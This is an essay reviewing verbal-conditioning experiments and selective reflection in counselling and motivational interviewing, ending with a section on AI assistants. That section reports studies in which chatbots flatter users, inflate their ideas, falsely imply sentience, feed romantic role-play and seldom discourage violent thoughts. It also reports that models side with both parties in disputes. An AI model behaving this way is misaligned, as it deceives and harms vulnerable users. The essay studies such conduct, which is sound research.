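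The students knew what result their teacher expected, and they counted the statements themselves while keeping up a conversation. Only one of them made a tape recording. Deciding what counts as one statement in live speech is also partly a matter of judgement. A student's own interruptions marked where each statement ended while he was agreeing or paraphrasing, but he had to choose the endings himself while he was silent. He might count a rambling sentence with three opinions in it as one statement if he stayed silent, but as three if he kept breaking in to agree.

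The steady overall rate of statements suggests that this did not distort the results much. But it does not rule out that some students were a little too ready to hear an "I think" when they expected one.

Verplanck considered whether the students had made up their data, but rejected the idea "without hesitation" because of their earlier work and the consistent results. He also doubted that expectation had biased their counting, since some had been sceptical beforehand. He suggested repeating the experiment with tape recordings.

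Nathan Azrin, William Holz, Roger Ulrich and Israel Goldiamond tried to repeat Verplanck's experiment in *The Control of the Content of Conversation Through Reinforcement* (1961), again using student experimenters. The students handed in data much like his. But when questioned informally afterwards, students admitted they had not followed the procedure, and some had invented data.

This undermines Verplanck's reasons for trusting his students, though it does not prove that they did the same. A student who knows the expected answer and makes up numbers will produce orderly, consistent results. Three of the 20 students in Verplanck's class had told him that they were unable to carry out the experiment. He found this interesting, but others may also have had trouble and not told him.

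Other evidence suggests that the procedure is harder than Verplanck's paper makes it look. Thompson reports that in a 1962 study by Ulrich, many speakers walked out when the listener only agreed with their opinions. Most people expect a conversation partner to say something new occasionally. Verplanck's students were supposed to do nothing but agree, or nothing but paraphrase, for ten minutes with people who knew them well, yet they reported almost no difficulty.

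Verplanck's numbers are therefore a poor basis for estimating how strongly agreement affects conversation. The general claim that small signals can change what people say does not depend on them, since Greenspoon's experiment and many later ones had better controls. But Verplanck's study is among the least reliable demonstrations of the effect, though it is also the most natural and the only one here that used paraphrase as a reward.

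### Did people work out the rule?

Greenspoon, using a short interview, found hardly anyone who knew what he was favouring. Wilson and Verplanck found many more. In their experiment with plural nouns, 12 of 14 speakers mentioned the signal when the experimenter asked them about the session, and six of them correctly named the kind of word it had followed. In the experiment with travel and living things, 13 of 15 speakers noticed the signal. Ten of the 13 could not correctly name the favoured kind, but five of those ten named part of it or something overlapping, such as "geographic locations" when the favoured kind was travel.

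One speaker explained, "I knew you liked cities, states, and countries, and so I said them." The speaker could not have stated the experimenter's rule, but the remark hardly describes an automatic process, because the speaker had formed a theory about what the listener liked and acted on it.

Don Dulany centred his criticism of Greenspoon on this point. When he repeated the plural noun experiment in 1961, none of the speakers could say that the signal had followed plural nouns, so by Greenspoon's standard all of them were unaware. But 34 thought the experimenter was studying their associations, and 11 of these believed the signal came when they stayed within a category. Dixon reports that those 11 showed a highly significant increase in plural nouns. People who thought the experimenter was studying associations but didn't link them to the signal showed a moderate increase, and people with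 no theory did no better than the control group.

A person with a wrong theory of the rule can still say the words being reinforced. Suppose an experimenter murmurs "mmm-hmm" whenever a woman says a plural noun. She says "rubies", hears the murmur and guesses that he wants jewels, so she says "emeralds", "diamonds" and "pearls", and hears it each time. When he interviews her, she says that he seemed to like jewels. He records that she did not know the rule and counts her as having learned without awareness, though she was deliberately following a different rule that happened to produce plural nouns.

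In 1962 Dulany proposed a fuller theory, in which a speaker forms a belief about which statements bring the signal, then a belief about what the experimenter wants, and finally an intention to say particular things. Only the intention should affect speech directly. In his data, performance had a correlation of 0.36 with the first belief, 0.57 with the second and 0.71 with the intention. Taken separately, these could account for about an eighth, a third and a half of the variation in performance (the squares of the correlations).

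This explains why some people can describe the rule and still show no gain. They know what the listener wants but don't care to provide it. But the correlations can't establish whether the intention or the change in speech came first. A speaker who notices himself saying plural nouns might conclude afterwards that he meant to.

In a 1964 experiment, L. Douglas DeNike tested whether people notice the rule behind a listener's signals before or after their speech changes. He murmured approval whenever they said a noun that referred to people, and had them write down their thoughts about the experiment after each block of words. Those who discovered the rule began to say more of these nouns at about the point where their notes first mentioned it. Those who never discovered it performed much like a comparison group whose signals didn't depend on what they said. This is the best piece of evidence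 against automatic conditioning, because it recorded people's thoughts during learning rather than in an interview afterwards. However, writing the notes may have encouraged people to look for a rule, so the experiment might exaggerate how often they would do so in ordinary conversation.

Charles Spielberger, who worked with DeNike, argued that earlier researchers had often missed people's awareness because they asked too few questions. Under his direction, Levin interviewed people briefly and then in more detail. Some people whose speech had changed seemed unaware in the short interview but showed in the longer one that they knew the rule. With long interviews, Spielberger found no evidence that unaware people had changed their speech.

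Many of the experiments that supported this conclusion used a task devised by Charles Taffel. The speaker sees a card with a verb and six pronouns and makes up a sentence, and the experimenter says "good" if it begins with a favoured pronoun such as "I" or "we". Dixon points out that this makes the rule obvious and gives the speaker time to think about it after each sentence. Speakers would be expected to work out the rule under these conditions, but doing so is much harder during an hour-long conversation about their mother.

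William Brewer went further in a 1974 review titled *There Is No Convincing Evidence for Operant or Classical Conditioning in Adult Humans*. He covered far more than verbal conditioning, including experiments on reflex-like responses such as blinking and sweating. He argued that people in all these experiments responded because they had formed conscious expectations about what would happen and what they ought to do. One of his main reasons was that researchers could often produce or abolish a supposedly conditioned response just by telling people what to expect, which should not be enough to abolish a purely automatic habit.

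### The evidence for learning without awareness

Brewer questioned the quality of the evidence, but some of it is better than his title suggests. In 1965 Dixon and William Oakes repeated a standard verbal conditioning experiment but gave some people a complicated colour-naming task during the pauses, to keep them from thinking about the rule. The favoured responses increased about as much in people who did the task as in those who didn't. Among people who didn't do the task, those who knew more about the rule showed a larger increase, but this relation disappeared among those who did.

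If people could improve only by working out the rule, keeping them busy should have reduced the improvement, so the result is hard for Dulany and Spielberger to explain. They could reply that people did form ideas about the rule but the colour task made them forget these before the interview. The task would then have interfered only with the measurement of awareness.

Kanfer and McBrearty's experiments suggest that whether people can be influenced without noticing may depend on how conspicuous the favoured statements are. When the experimenter favoured mildly hostile words over neutral ones, some people said more of them without being able to report the rule. When the hostile words were intense, the increase was larger, but only people who were aware of the rule showed it. A counsellor's preferences are probably closer to the mild case, since few would be obvious to a client.

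Some of the other evidence has not lasted. Verplanck, in *Unaware of where's awareness* (1962), tried to show that what people say about a rule can differ from what they do. Students sorted picture cards into two piles and, before placing each card, stated aloud the rule they were following. For one group, the experimenter said "Right" or "Wrong" based on where they put the card. Once they had learned to sort correctly, he began calling four in ten of their correct placements wrong. After a while, they stated a workable rule on only 48.4 per cent of trials but placed 71.8 per cent of the cards correctly. Verplanck took the gap as a sign that their behaviour did not depend on their stated rules.

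But with only two piles, if the students used a bad rule on the remaining 51.6 per cent of trials, they would still get about half of them right by luck. That adds 25.8 points to the 48.4 and gives 74.2 per cent, slightly more than they achieved. According to Dixon, Dulany showed in 1963 that the finding was a statistical artefact.

In another group, the experimenter responded only to the rule students stated, whatever they then did with the card. These students stated a workable rule on 94.2 per cent of trials but placed only 76.8 per cent of cards correctly. Luck can't explain why they did worse at placing cards than at stating rules. But the rule was to put cards with one main object on the right and cards with several on the left, and a student could sincerely follow it while disagreeing with the experimenter about whether a picture had one main object.

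Stronger evidence that people can learn without awareness comes from outside verbal conditioning. In 1959 Ralph Hefferline and colleagues attached electrodes to people's hands to detect thumb-muscle twitches too small for them to notice, and let these twitches switch off an unpleasant noise. The twitches became more frequent even in people who had no idea that they were controlling the noise. It is hard to see how they could have intended a movement they didn't know they were making. The experiment shows that adults can learn this way, though a thumb twitch is very different from a decision to talk about one's father.

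Howard Rosenfeld and Donald Baer (1969) ran an experiment closer to conversation, in which the experimenter was the one being conditioned. He believed that he was conditioning the behaviour of a man he was interviewing, but the man was an accomplice who produced the desired behaviour only when the experimenter used a particular kind of verbal prompt. The experimenter used that prompt more and more without noticing. He knew verbal conditioning well and was thinking about it at the time, but his attention was on the other man. A counsellor who is intent on a client may be influenced in the same way.

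### What interviews can and cannot settle

Most of the dispute was about the interviews used to find out what speakers had noticed. A short interview misses people who had a vague or partly correct idea of the pattern, but a long one may give them the idea, as Greenspoon argued in 1963. If the interviewer asks whether the speaker noticed a sound, and then whether it came after any particular sort of word, the speaker may think back over the session and see the pattern for the first time. The interviewer will then record awareness that the speaker didn't have while talking.

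Krasner and Leonard Ullmann pointed out that listeners can also influence speakers' answers about what they noticed. An interviewer who brightens at the mention of plural nouns may get more reports of having noticed them. Some people who saw through the experiment may also keep quiet for fear of spoiling it.

*The relationship between awareness and verbal conditioning*, by Richman, Riddle and colleagues, shows how uncertain these reports are. The researchers told half of the speakers beforehand which responses would bring the signal. The informed speakers gave more of those responses even before any signals began, presumably because they were trying to help. Once the signals started, the two groups no longer differed. The researchers also found no difference in the percentage they classed as aware. Either nearly all the uninformed speakers who could work out the rule had done so, or the test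 of awareness missed people whom the researchers had told the rule.

For such reasons, Leo Postman and Julius Sassenrath concluded in 1961 that studies of awareness could not show whether rewards strengthen behaviour directly (Estes, 1967, *Reinforcement in Human Learning*). That seems too pessimistic after DeNike's experiment, which did not rely on memory. Taken together, the studies suggest that the large gains in verbal conditioning came mostly from people who had some idea of what the listener wanted, and that smaller changes can occur without one. Nobody has measured how common these unaware changes are in ordinary conversation.

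Whether a speaker counts as aware may matter less for her independence than the two sides thought. A client might have only a faint impression that her counsellor likes it when she talks about her feelings, and might never put it into words unless asked. Greenspoon would have called her unaware and Spielberger would probably have called her aware, but she would be talking about her feelings more in either case.

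### Saying "good" to an opinion

In 1956 Donald Hildum and Roger Brown tested whether an interviewer could influence the opinions people express. They telephoned Harvard students and asked for their views on the university's policy of general education. For some students the interviewer said "good" after each answer that favoured the policy, and for others after each answer that opposed it. The students' answers shifted towards whichever side the interviewer reinforced with "good". Saying "mm-hmm" in the same way had no reliable effect.

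An interviewer in such a study could give away his views through his tone of voice when reading the questions. Thompson notes that the interviewer was a trained linguist who took care to keep his intonation the same. The result gave pollsters reason for caution, because their interviewers often say something encouraging to keep people on the line. But it did not show that anyone had changed their mind, since students might give a friendly interviewer the answers he seemed to want while keeping their own opinions.

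In a 1965 study at the University of Hawaii, Chester Insko had interviewers telephone students about a proposal to hold Aloha Week, a local festival, in the spring. The interviewers said "good" after favourable answers with some students and after unfavourable answers with others. About a week later, the students filled in a questionnaire in class on several local matters, including the festival. Those who had heard "good" after favourable answers still favoured the proposal more than those who had heard it after unfavourable ones.

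By then the students had no interviewer to please, and the questionnaire had no obvious connection with the telephone call, so politeness is unlikely to explain the difference. Consistency is a more plausible explanation, since a student who remembered speaking up for the festival might feel bound to do so again. Even then, the call would still have affected the students' answers a week later. But few students probably felt strongly about the issue, and a week is short, so the experiment gives little idea of what would happen to a person's views about a marriage or a religion.

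### Information and liking

In *A Test of Three Interpretations of Attitudinal Verbal Reinforcement* (1969), Insko and Robert Cialdini offered an explanation that doesn't rely on automatic conditioning. On their account, when an interviewer says "good", people learn what the interviewer thinks about the issue and that the interviewer approves of them. The approval makes them like the interviewer, which makes them readier to agree.

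The account fits the failure of "mm-hmm" in Hildum and Brown's survey. During a list of questions over the telephone, "mm-hmm" may mean only that the interviewer has heard the answer and is moving on. "Good" is harder to take that way. If a sound worked automatically, its meaning should matter less. George Mandler and Walter Kaplan had already found in 1956 that the same "mmm-hmm" acted as a reward for some people in the plural noun task and as a punishment for others, depending on whether they took it as approval or disapproval.

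It also predicts that listeners should have the most influence when they are generally warm and detectably warmer about one side. An interviewer who says "good" after every answer, whichever side it favours, will seem pleasant but give people no opinion to move towards. One who makes his own view plain in a cold or irritated way gives people no reason to want to agree with it.

Estes had drawn a similar distinction from experiments on quite different tasks. He argued that rewards inform people about which responses bring which results and motivate them to choose some responses over others, without strengthening any response directly. In one experiment, students learned pairs of letters and numbers. Some found out immediately whether each answer was correct, and others waited until the pair came round again, usually more than a minute later. If reward strengthens a response by following it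 closely, immediate confirmation should have helped. The students who received it took an average of 8.96 rounds to learn the list, and those who waited took 7.71, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

In another experiment, students chose between two responses that earned different numbers of points. When they saw only the points for the response they had chosen, they learned faster if the two rewards were far apart. When they also saw what the other response would have earned, they learned about twice as fast, and the size of the gap no longer affected their speed. Students in both conditions received the same rewards for the same choices, so the extra information must have caused the difference.

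An experiment with a different method points the same way. Psychologists had reported that people come to like a neutral word if they repeatedly see it while hearing pleasant words such as "beautiful". Page (1969) questioned people after this procedure and found that the apparent change in attitude came from those who had worked out what the experimenter wanted and were cooperating. No listener was approving of what they said, so the study doesn't bear directly on conversation, but it shows that researchers can easily mistake cooperation for conditioning.

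If influence works through inference and the wish to please, critics of Rogers don't need to prove that clients are conditioned like pigeons. A client usually arrives wanting help and assuming that the counsellor knows what a good client does. If her counsellor is a little warmer when she speaks clearly about her problems, as Truax reported of Rogers, she can learn what he values and try to provide it. She may see this as making good use of the session.

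This influence may also work faster than a habit that builds up over many rewards. One well-placed "good" can reveal what a listener thinks, and a speaker who has understood it may need no reminders. A researcher who looks for a gradual increase over an hour could miss a change that happened in the first five minutes. The signal does not have to be a sound or a smile, since the students in Wilson and Verplanck's experiment influenced speakers by writing words down. Only experiments with AI models can show how far this extends to replies on a screen.

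Insko and Cialdini's account also casts doubt on one of Rogers's safeguards, the steady, generous acceptance that he believed would leave clients free because they would have no approval to seek. People are more willing to agree with someone who likes them, so a counsellor who is warm to his client throughout may give her more reason to care about the few moments when he is warmer still.

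## What have later studies of counselling shown about selective reflection?

Most verbal conditioning experiments used murmurs or the word "good" as reinforcement. Later research on counselling has studied reflection itself, mainly in motivational interviewing, a method that grew out of Rogers's. Truax's analysis suggested that Rogers favoured some of the client's statements over others while claiming only to follow. Counsellors who use motivational interviewing do this deliberately.

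Counsellors mostly use motivational interviewing with people who are unsure about giving up something harmful, such as heavy drinking. Change talk is anything the client says in favour of changing, and sustain talk is anything the client says in favour of carrying on as before. The counsellor listens sympathetically to both but tries to draw out and strengthen the change talk, so that the client argues for change.

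William Miller, the American psychologist who devised motivational interviewing, did not plan it. Miller and Rose (2009), in *Toward a Theory of Motivational Interviewing*, recall that he was in Norway to lecture on behaviour therapy when a group of young psychologists asked him to role-play how he would respond to their clients. They kept interrupting to ask why he had said something. In answering them, he found that he had been following a model he was not aware of, which differed from the behaviour therapy he was teaching. It centred on "responding differentially to client speech" within an empathic style like Rogers's.

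This is a recollection from decades later, but it is a rare case of a counsellor discovering his own selectivity. Although Miller was an expert on therapy, he still needed observers to question him remark by remark. He then wrote the preference down as a guideline that other counsellors could learn. CASAA's *Project ELICIT* argues that if recognising and reinforcing such statements is central to the method, training should concentrate on it.

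*Impact of Computer-Mediated Versus Face-to-Face Motivational-Type Interviews on Participants’ Language* lists six forms of change talk, with examples from conversations about cannabis. A client may express a desire to cut down, an ability to live without the drug, a reason ("I'm going to lose my kids"), a need, a readiness or a commitment. Sustain talk has the same six forms in the other direction. Coders also rate the strength of each statement from +5 to −5, so a vow counts for more than a vague wish.

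### Coding a session one utterance at a time

Gosens, de Jonge and colleagues (2026), in *The Language of Change Among Individuals With Mild Intellectual Disability*, show how researchers turn a conversation into numbers. They transcribed 35 sessions of treatment for alcohol or cannabis problems and divided them into utterances. Coders gave each therapist utterance one of 34 labels and each client utterance one of 17, and the researchers then merged the labels into broader groups. The coders agreed closely, with a kappa of 0.88, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

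The therapists reflected change talk 599 times, and the client's next utterance was change talk 223 times, a transition probability of 0.37. If clients' utterances had been unrelated to what the therapist had just said, the expected number would have been 63, or about 0.11. Reflecting sustain talk similarly led to more sustain talk, which followed 31 per cent of the time instead of the expected 6 per cent. The study had only four clients, so it shows little about how much people differ.

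*Active Ingredients and Mechanisms of Change in Motivational Interviewing for Smoking Cessation* covers more people, in 109 sessions between four coaches and 24 heart patients who smoked or had recently stopped. The table shows what percentage of each kind of patient statement came directly after various replies. Some rows don't add up to 100 because of rounding.

| What the coach had just done | Change talk | Sustain talk | Neutral |
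|---|---|---|---|
| Reflected something in favour of quitting | 76 | 5 | 20 |
| Reflected something in favour of smoking | 16 | 58 | 25 |
| Reflected both sides | 43 | 21 | 36 |
| Affirmed, supported, asked permission or stressed the patient's control | 19 | 3 | 78 |
| All patient statements, for comparison | 39 | 16 | 45 |

Patients mostly continued with whichever side the coach had reflected. After the coach affirmed or supported them, they usually said something neutral. *Active Ingredients and Mechanisms of Change in Motivational Interviewing for Medication Adherence*, a study of 66 sessions with patients who had schizophrenia, found the same for affirmations and remarks that emphasised the patient's control, which were followed by a neutral statement nine times out of ten. Praise may still build goodwill that affects the conversation later, but the content of a reflection seems to influence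 a client's next statement more than approval does.

The probabilities in the table probably overstate the influence of reflection. A coach usually has to wait for change talk before reflecting it, and a patient who has just given one reason for quitting may well be about to give another. A fairer comparison would include only the moments after a patient's change talk, and measure how often more change talk came next when the coach reflected it and when the coach did something else.

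The way change talk is coded adds to the problem. In one exchange that Gosens and colleagues quote, the therapist tells a client that she is saying she wants to stop smoking weed completely. The client answers "Yes", which is coded as change talk. She may have meant it, but the therapist supplied the words. People often say yes to a roughly correct summary because correcting it is more trouble, so some of the change talk that follows reflections may be little more than politeness.

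It is also unclear how selective the coaches in the smoking study were. They reflected quitting 1,154 times and smoking 542 times, but patients also made more statements in favour of quitting (3,234) than in favour of smoking (1,308). There were 36 reflections on quitting for every 100 statements in favour of it, and 41 reflections on smoking for every 100 statements in favour of smoking. By this measure, the coaches did not favour change talk. The measure is rough, since a coach can reflect one statement twice or turn a neutral remark into one about quitting. Still, the study is better evidence of what happens after each kind of reflection than of a bias in these coaches.

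### An experiment that switched the selection on and off

An experiment can separate a counsellor's influence from what a client would have said anyway. In *Chasing change talk* (Glynn and Moyers, 2010), nine graduate students in clinical psychology talked to 47 undergraduates who were concerned about their drinking. In each conversation, the student clinician alternated between two approaches in the order ABAB. In one, the clinician tried to evoke change talk and responded to it when it came. In the other, functional analysis, the clinician explored what led up to the undergraduate's drinking and what the undergraduate got from it, and did not reward change talk.

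The percentage of change talk was higher when the clinicians were evoking it than in the other condition, by an average of 1.19 standard deviations. Psychologists conventionally call 0.8 large. Chance would almost never produce such a result (t = 6.56, with 46 degrees of freedom). Dividing 6.56 by the square root of 47 gives 0.96, which is the average difference divided by the standard deviation of the differences across clients. If those differences were roughly normally distributed, about five clients in six gave a larger share of change talk when the clinician was seeking it.

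This experiment is close to the test Skinner recommended, because the same clients talked to the same clinicians and only the way of responding changed. It resembles Verplanck's experiment on opinions, but it measured movement in one direction, towards change, whereas Verplanck's students reinforced every opinion. Clients' growing motivation can't easily explain the result, because the clinicians switched at points set by the design, not when clients became more motivated.

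But the experiment tested a whole counselling approach, so it doesn't show the effect of reflection alone. Evoking change talk includes asking for it, and someone who hears "What worries you about your drinking?" is likely to mention worries. Caracena's distinction between eliciting and reinforcing applies here too. Functional analysis was not a neutral baseline either. Asking what people get from drinking invites them to describe its attractions, which may have reduced change talk and produced some of the gap.

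An earlier experiment also supports the general result. According to Miller and Rose, a 1993 trial randomly assigned problem drinkers to one of two styles of feedback about their drinking. Counsellors tried to persuade one group to change and confronted their objections. With the other group, the same counsellors used reflective listening and drew out the drinkers' own concerns. The reflective group produced about twice as much change talk and half as much resistance. Anyone who wanted to move a client towards a conclusion would therefore have done better to reflect than to argue, at least judging by what the client said.

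### Does the talk lead to change?

The theory behind motivational interviewing is that the counsellor's technique brings out change talk, and that change talk leads to changed behaviour. Magill, Gaume and colleagues (2014), in *The Technical Hypothesis of Motivational Interviewing*, tested both parts of this theory by pooling 12 studies with 1,004 people. Magill, Apodaca and colleagues (2018), in *A Meta-Analysis of Motivational Interviewing Process*, did the same with 36 studies and 3,025 people.

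In the larger analysis, counsellors who made more use of the method's recommended skills, such as open questions, reflections and affirmations, heard more change talk, with a correlation of 0.55. They also heard more sustain talk, with a correlation of 0.40, although the theory predicted less. Both correlations are partly due to session length, which ranged from 15 minutes to two hours, because longer sessions allow more use of the skills and more talk of both kinds.

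Proportions largely avoid this problem. The correlation between the share of a counsellor's behaviour that fitted the method and the share of the client's talk that favoured change was only 0.11, which accounts for about 1 per cent of the variation. This need not contradict the large effect that Glynn and Moyers found, because the two studies measured different things. The meta-analysis counted a reflection as good practice whether it took up the client's case for change or against it, so a counsellor who reflected only the pleasures of drinking could have scored well. The correlation therefore concerns how closely counsellors kept to the general style, and is very weak evidence about the effect of reflecting one side more than the other. Nearly all of these counsellors were also working under supervision in clinical trials, so they may not have differed enough for a strong correlation to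 appear.

What clients say is less strongly linked to their later behaviour than a counsellor's reply is to the client's next statement. In the 2018 analysis, the amount of change talk (talk in favour of change) did not predict whether people later cut down on the risky behaviour. The amount of sustain talk (talk against change) predicted worse outcomes, with a correlation of 0.19, and a higher share of change talk went with some improvement, with a correlation of 0.16. The 2014 analysis found much the same. *Temporal pathways of change in two randomized controlled trials*, which reports on treatment for harmful drinking in Goa, also found that sustain talk mattered more for later drinking than change talk did.

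If both correlations were entirely causal, and a counsellor's technique affected the client's later behaviour only through the client's talk, the correlation between technique and behaviour would be about 0.11 × 0.16, or 0.02. That is far too small to notice in practice. Magill and colleagues concluded that more must be happening in these sessions than the theory describes.

The correlations may not be causal. A man who intends to keep drinking will probably defend drinking in the session and keep drinking afterwards, whatever the counsellor reflects. Miller and Rose doubt that saying the words causes change, since chanting "I will change" a hundred times seems unlikely to change anyone. They think it more plausible that a client privately makes a decision, which leads to both the talk and the new behaviour. If so, a counsellor who draws out more change talk by skilful reflection may do so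 without the client having decided to change.

Miller and Rose describe an analysis by the psycholinguist Paul Amrhein that gives some reason to worry about this. He rated how strongly clients in drug treatment committed themselves, at each stage of a single session, to giving up drugs. Among those who later did well, commitment rose fairly steadily. Among those who did badly, it rose at first, dropped when the counsellor presented the results of an assessment, and then climbed steeply as the counsellor went back to motivational interviewing. In the last tenth of the session, when the counsellor asked for a commitment to a plan, it fell back to ambivalence, although these clients had been producing strong change talk a few minutes earlier.

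A 2001 trial by Sellman and colleagues compared the selective method with a nondirective one. Problem drinkers received nondirective counselling, a single feedback session, or motivational enhancement therapy, which combines motivational interviewing with feedback from an assessment. Heavy drinking fell significantly more in the motivational group than in either of the others. Miller and Rose credit the method's technical side. They may be right, but the motivational group received feedback as well as selective listening, and the combination may have worked better than either part alone. The trial shows that a directive method related to Rogers's can change behaviour more than a nondirective one, but not how much of the difference was due to selective reflection.

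There is good evidence that counsellors can change what a client says next, and fairly good evidence that they can change the balance of what a client says for as long as they keep trying to. There is much weaker evidence that this balance affects what the client does months later.

### What a restatement keeps and drops

Coding schemes label a reflection by the side it takes up, but they record little about how it does so. Conversation analysts, who study recordings of talk in fine detail, call a restatement a formulation. Heritage and Watson (1979), in *Formulations as conversational objects*, drew attention to how people in a conversation stop to say what they have been saying. A formulation preserves part of the earlier talk, deletes part and transforms the rest.

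People use formulations for very different purposes. *Conversation analysis and the study of social institutions* compares psychiatric interviews with televised political ones, where the interviewer can use a formulation to clarify, transform or challenge the politician's statement. A politician who hears "So you're saying taxes will rise" knows to be on guard. There is much less reason for a client to be wary when a counsellor sums up her evening, although the counsellor has also chosen which parts of her account to keep.

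Counsellors know that reflections let them choose what to emphasise. Motivational interviewing distinguishes simple reflections, which stay close to what the client said, from complex ones, which add meaning or emphasis. *Examining the Impact of Race on Motivational Interviewing Implementation and Outcomes* explains that a counsellor can use reflections to emphasise different parts of a statement, and that complex ones are meant to draw the client's attention to ambivalence or to a gap between what she does and what she wants.

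Requiring counsellors to stay close to the client's own words may not prevent selection. Janet Bavelas and her colleagues have studied how closely therapists do this by examining recorded sessions utterance by utterance. Franklin (2016) reports that, in this research, solution-focused therapists used more of their clients' exact words and more positive language than cognitive-behavioural therapists or motivational interviewers did. Solution-focused therapists concentrate on what is already going well and how to get more of it.

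A therapist can repeat a client's words faithfully and still steer the conversation by repeating mostly the hopeful ones. Solution-focused therapists keep close to the client's words, but their method openly favours talk about improvement, and the solution-focused therapist in the SICOLENTE study stayed on that subject more often than the cognitive-behavioural one. Some of the positive language may have come from the therapists' questions rather than their restatements.

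### One sentence, three accurate reflections

Suppose a woman who has come to talk about her drinking says, "Wine is the only thing that's mine in the evening, but I'm horrible to the kids next morning, and my husband never notices." A counsellor could reflect this in at least three ways.

| Reflection | What it leaves out | Where it leads |
|---|---|---|
| "You're horrible to the kids next morning." | The comfort of the wine; the husband | The harm her drinking does, and reasons to stop |
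| "Wine is the only thing that's yours in the evening." | The children; the husband | What she would lose by stopping |
| "Your husband never notices." | The wine; the children | Her marriage |

Apart from the change from "I" and "my" to "you" and "your", every word of each reflection is the client's. All three would therefore get a perfect score on a count of how many of the counsellor's words came from the client. Counting how many of the client's words each reflection keeps is more revealing. Of the 23 words in her sentence, the reflections keep seven, ten and four.

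If she responded like the average patient in the smoking study, she would follow the reflection about the children with change talk 76 per cent of the time, and the one about the wine with sustain talk 58 per cent of the time. After a neutral reflection, such as the one about her husband, she would say something neutral 86 per cent of the time. These figures come from other people talking about a different habit, and they partly reflect patients continuing with what they were already saying, which the coaches did not cause. Even so, she could plausibly spend the next few minutes building a case for giving up wine, defending it or complaining about her husband, depending on which accurate reflection she heard.

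So a counsellor can restate a client's words accurately while still favouring some of them over others. Rogers and his students worked hard on accurate reflection, but skill at it doesn't make a counsellor even-handed.

A counsellor could try to be fair by reflecting both sides: "Wine is the only thing that's yours in the evening, and you're horrible to the kids next morning." The smoking study gives this some support, since the shares of change talk and sustain talk after two-sided reflections did not differ significantly from their usual levels. But although this reflection is even-handed about whether she should stop drinking, it leaves out her husband, and it could keep her on the question of drinking for an hour when she had hoped to talk about her marriage.

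## Do AI assistants respond more favourably to some user statements than to others?

Motivational interviewers favour some statements on purpose, and Rogers seems to have done so without meaning to. An AI assistant could do the same whenever it restates or develops a user's idea. Most research on how assistants treat users' views is about sycophancy, an AI model's tendency to agree with, flatter or defer to a user at the cost of accuracy or sound judgement. This differs from selective reinforcement, because an assistant can be extremely sycophantic without favouring any view over another.

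Suppose one assistant agrees with 90 per cent of users' reasons for leaving a job and 90 per cent of their reasons for staying. Another agrees with 60 per cent of the reasons for leaving and 30 per cent of the reasons for staying. The first assistant is more sycophantic, but only the second is selective. A study that only counted agreements would make the first look worse, even though the second is more likely to steer users towards resigning.

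An assistant that agrees with every opinion may still encourage people to state more opinions, as agreement reportedly did in Verplanck's experiment. If it answered questions plainly, it would favour opinions over questions. Calling an assistant selective therefore makes sense only in relation to particular kinds of statement, and the evidence has to compare its responses to those kinds.

A single user will find the two patterns hard to tell apart, because most people argue mainly for one side. Someone who gives only reasons for leaving and always hears agreement doesn't find out how the assistant would have answered reasons for staying.

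### Conversations that went badly

In *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs*, Moore, Anthis and colleagues (2026) analysed the conversations of 19 people who reported that chatbots had harmed them psychologically. The logs contain 391,562 messages, and every user showed signs of delusional thinking. Most of the conversations were with GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024. The researchers drew up 28 codes for what users and chatbots said and had a Google model apply them. The model's labels agreed only moderately with those of human raters (a kappa of 0.57), but the human raters agreed with each other only slightly more (0.61).

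More than 80 per cent of the chatbots' messages showed signs of sycophancy. The figure is more than 70 per cent in a chart in the same paper that gives each user equal weight. In 37.5 per cent of their messages, the chatbots ascribed grand significance to the user or the user's ideas. One told a user that an idea was the kind that "becomes multibillion-dollar IP".

Another 'sign of sycophancy' was the reflective summary, which appeared in 36.3 per cent of the chatbots' messages. Such a summary is close to Rogers's reflection, so a competent counsellor would also score highly on this measure. A message needed only one of six signs to count as sycophantic, so some of the 80 per cent that did may simply have restated what the user said. However, the researchers noticed that chatbots often rephrased and extended a user's idea, affirmed it, and then told the user that it had grand implications.

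These totals can't show whether the chatbots were selective. The study had no comparison group of ordinary users, who may have received just as much flattery. The 19 people were also willing to report harm, and many came from a support group, so the figures describe conversations that went badly rather than chatbot conversations in general.

In the logs, after a user expressed romantic interest, the chatbot was 7.4 times more likely than usual to express romantic interest in its next few messages, and 3.9 times more likely to claim or imply that it was sentient. These responses were contingent on what the user said, but the ratios probably overstate how much the user's message mattered. The usual rate is based on all the conversations, including those about physics or business, and a chatbot in the middle of a romantic role-play would be likely to say such things anyway.

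Conversations also tended to last more than twice as long after either side expressed romantic interest as after other messages, and more than 50 per cent longer after the chatbot misrepresented itself as sentient. The researchers controlled for how far into the conversation each message came, but a user who is already absorbed may both express love and keep typing.

The chatbots discouraged self-harm in 56.4 per cent of cases when users expressed suicidal thoughts, but discouraged violence in only 16.7 per cent of cases when users expressed violent thoughts. Two researchers had checked all of these user messages by hand. Only 69 messages expressed suicidal thoughts and 82 expressed violent thoughts, so a few users may account for much of the difference.

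### Siding with both parties

A better way to separate uniform from selective agreement is to show a model both sides of the same dispute. *ELEPHANT* (Cheng, Yu and colleagues, 2026) does this as part of a benchmark, a standard set of tests, for social sycophancy, which it defines as excessive protection of a user's "face", the image of themselves that people want others to accept. A model can protect face by comforting the user, avoiding plain advice or leaving the user's version of events unchallenged.

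The researchers first compared 11 models with people who had answered the same requests for advice. The models offered emotional validation in 72 per cent of their replies and the people in 22 per cent. The models accepted the user's framing of the problem in 88 per cent of replies and the people in 60 per cent. A related paper, *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, found that AI models affirmed users' actions 49 per cent more often than humans did. These results show that models are generally more agreeable than people, but the models could still be treating every user alike.

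For the test with both sides of a dispute, Cheng and colleagues took 1,591 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they behaved badly. Forum users had judged each of these posters not at fault. The researchers had GPT-4o rewrite each story from the other person's point of view, then asked the models for a one-word verdict on each version. On average, the models cleared both parties in 48 per cent of the disputes. The table shows this rate for selected models, and how often they accepted both parties' framing in full replies.

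| Model | Cleared both parties (%) | Accepted both parties' framing (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 15 | 59 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 15 | 46 |
| GPT-5 | 22 | 81 |
| GPT-4o | 40 | 74 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 65 | 70 |
| Llama 3 8B | 68 | 80 |
| Average of all 11 models | 48 | 76 |

GPT-5 rarely cleared both parties, but it accepted both versions of events about four times in five. Users normally receive a full reply instead of a one-word verdict, so two people who had quarrelled could each feel that GPT-5 had accepted their account.

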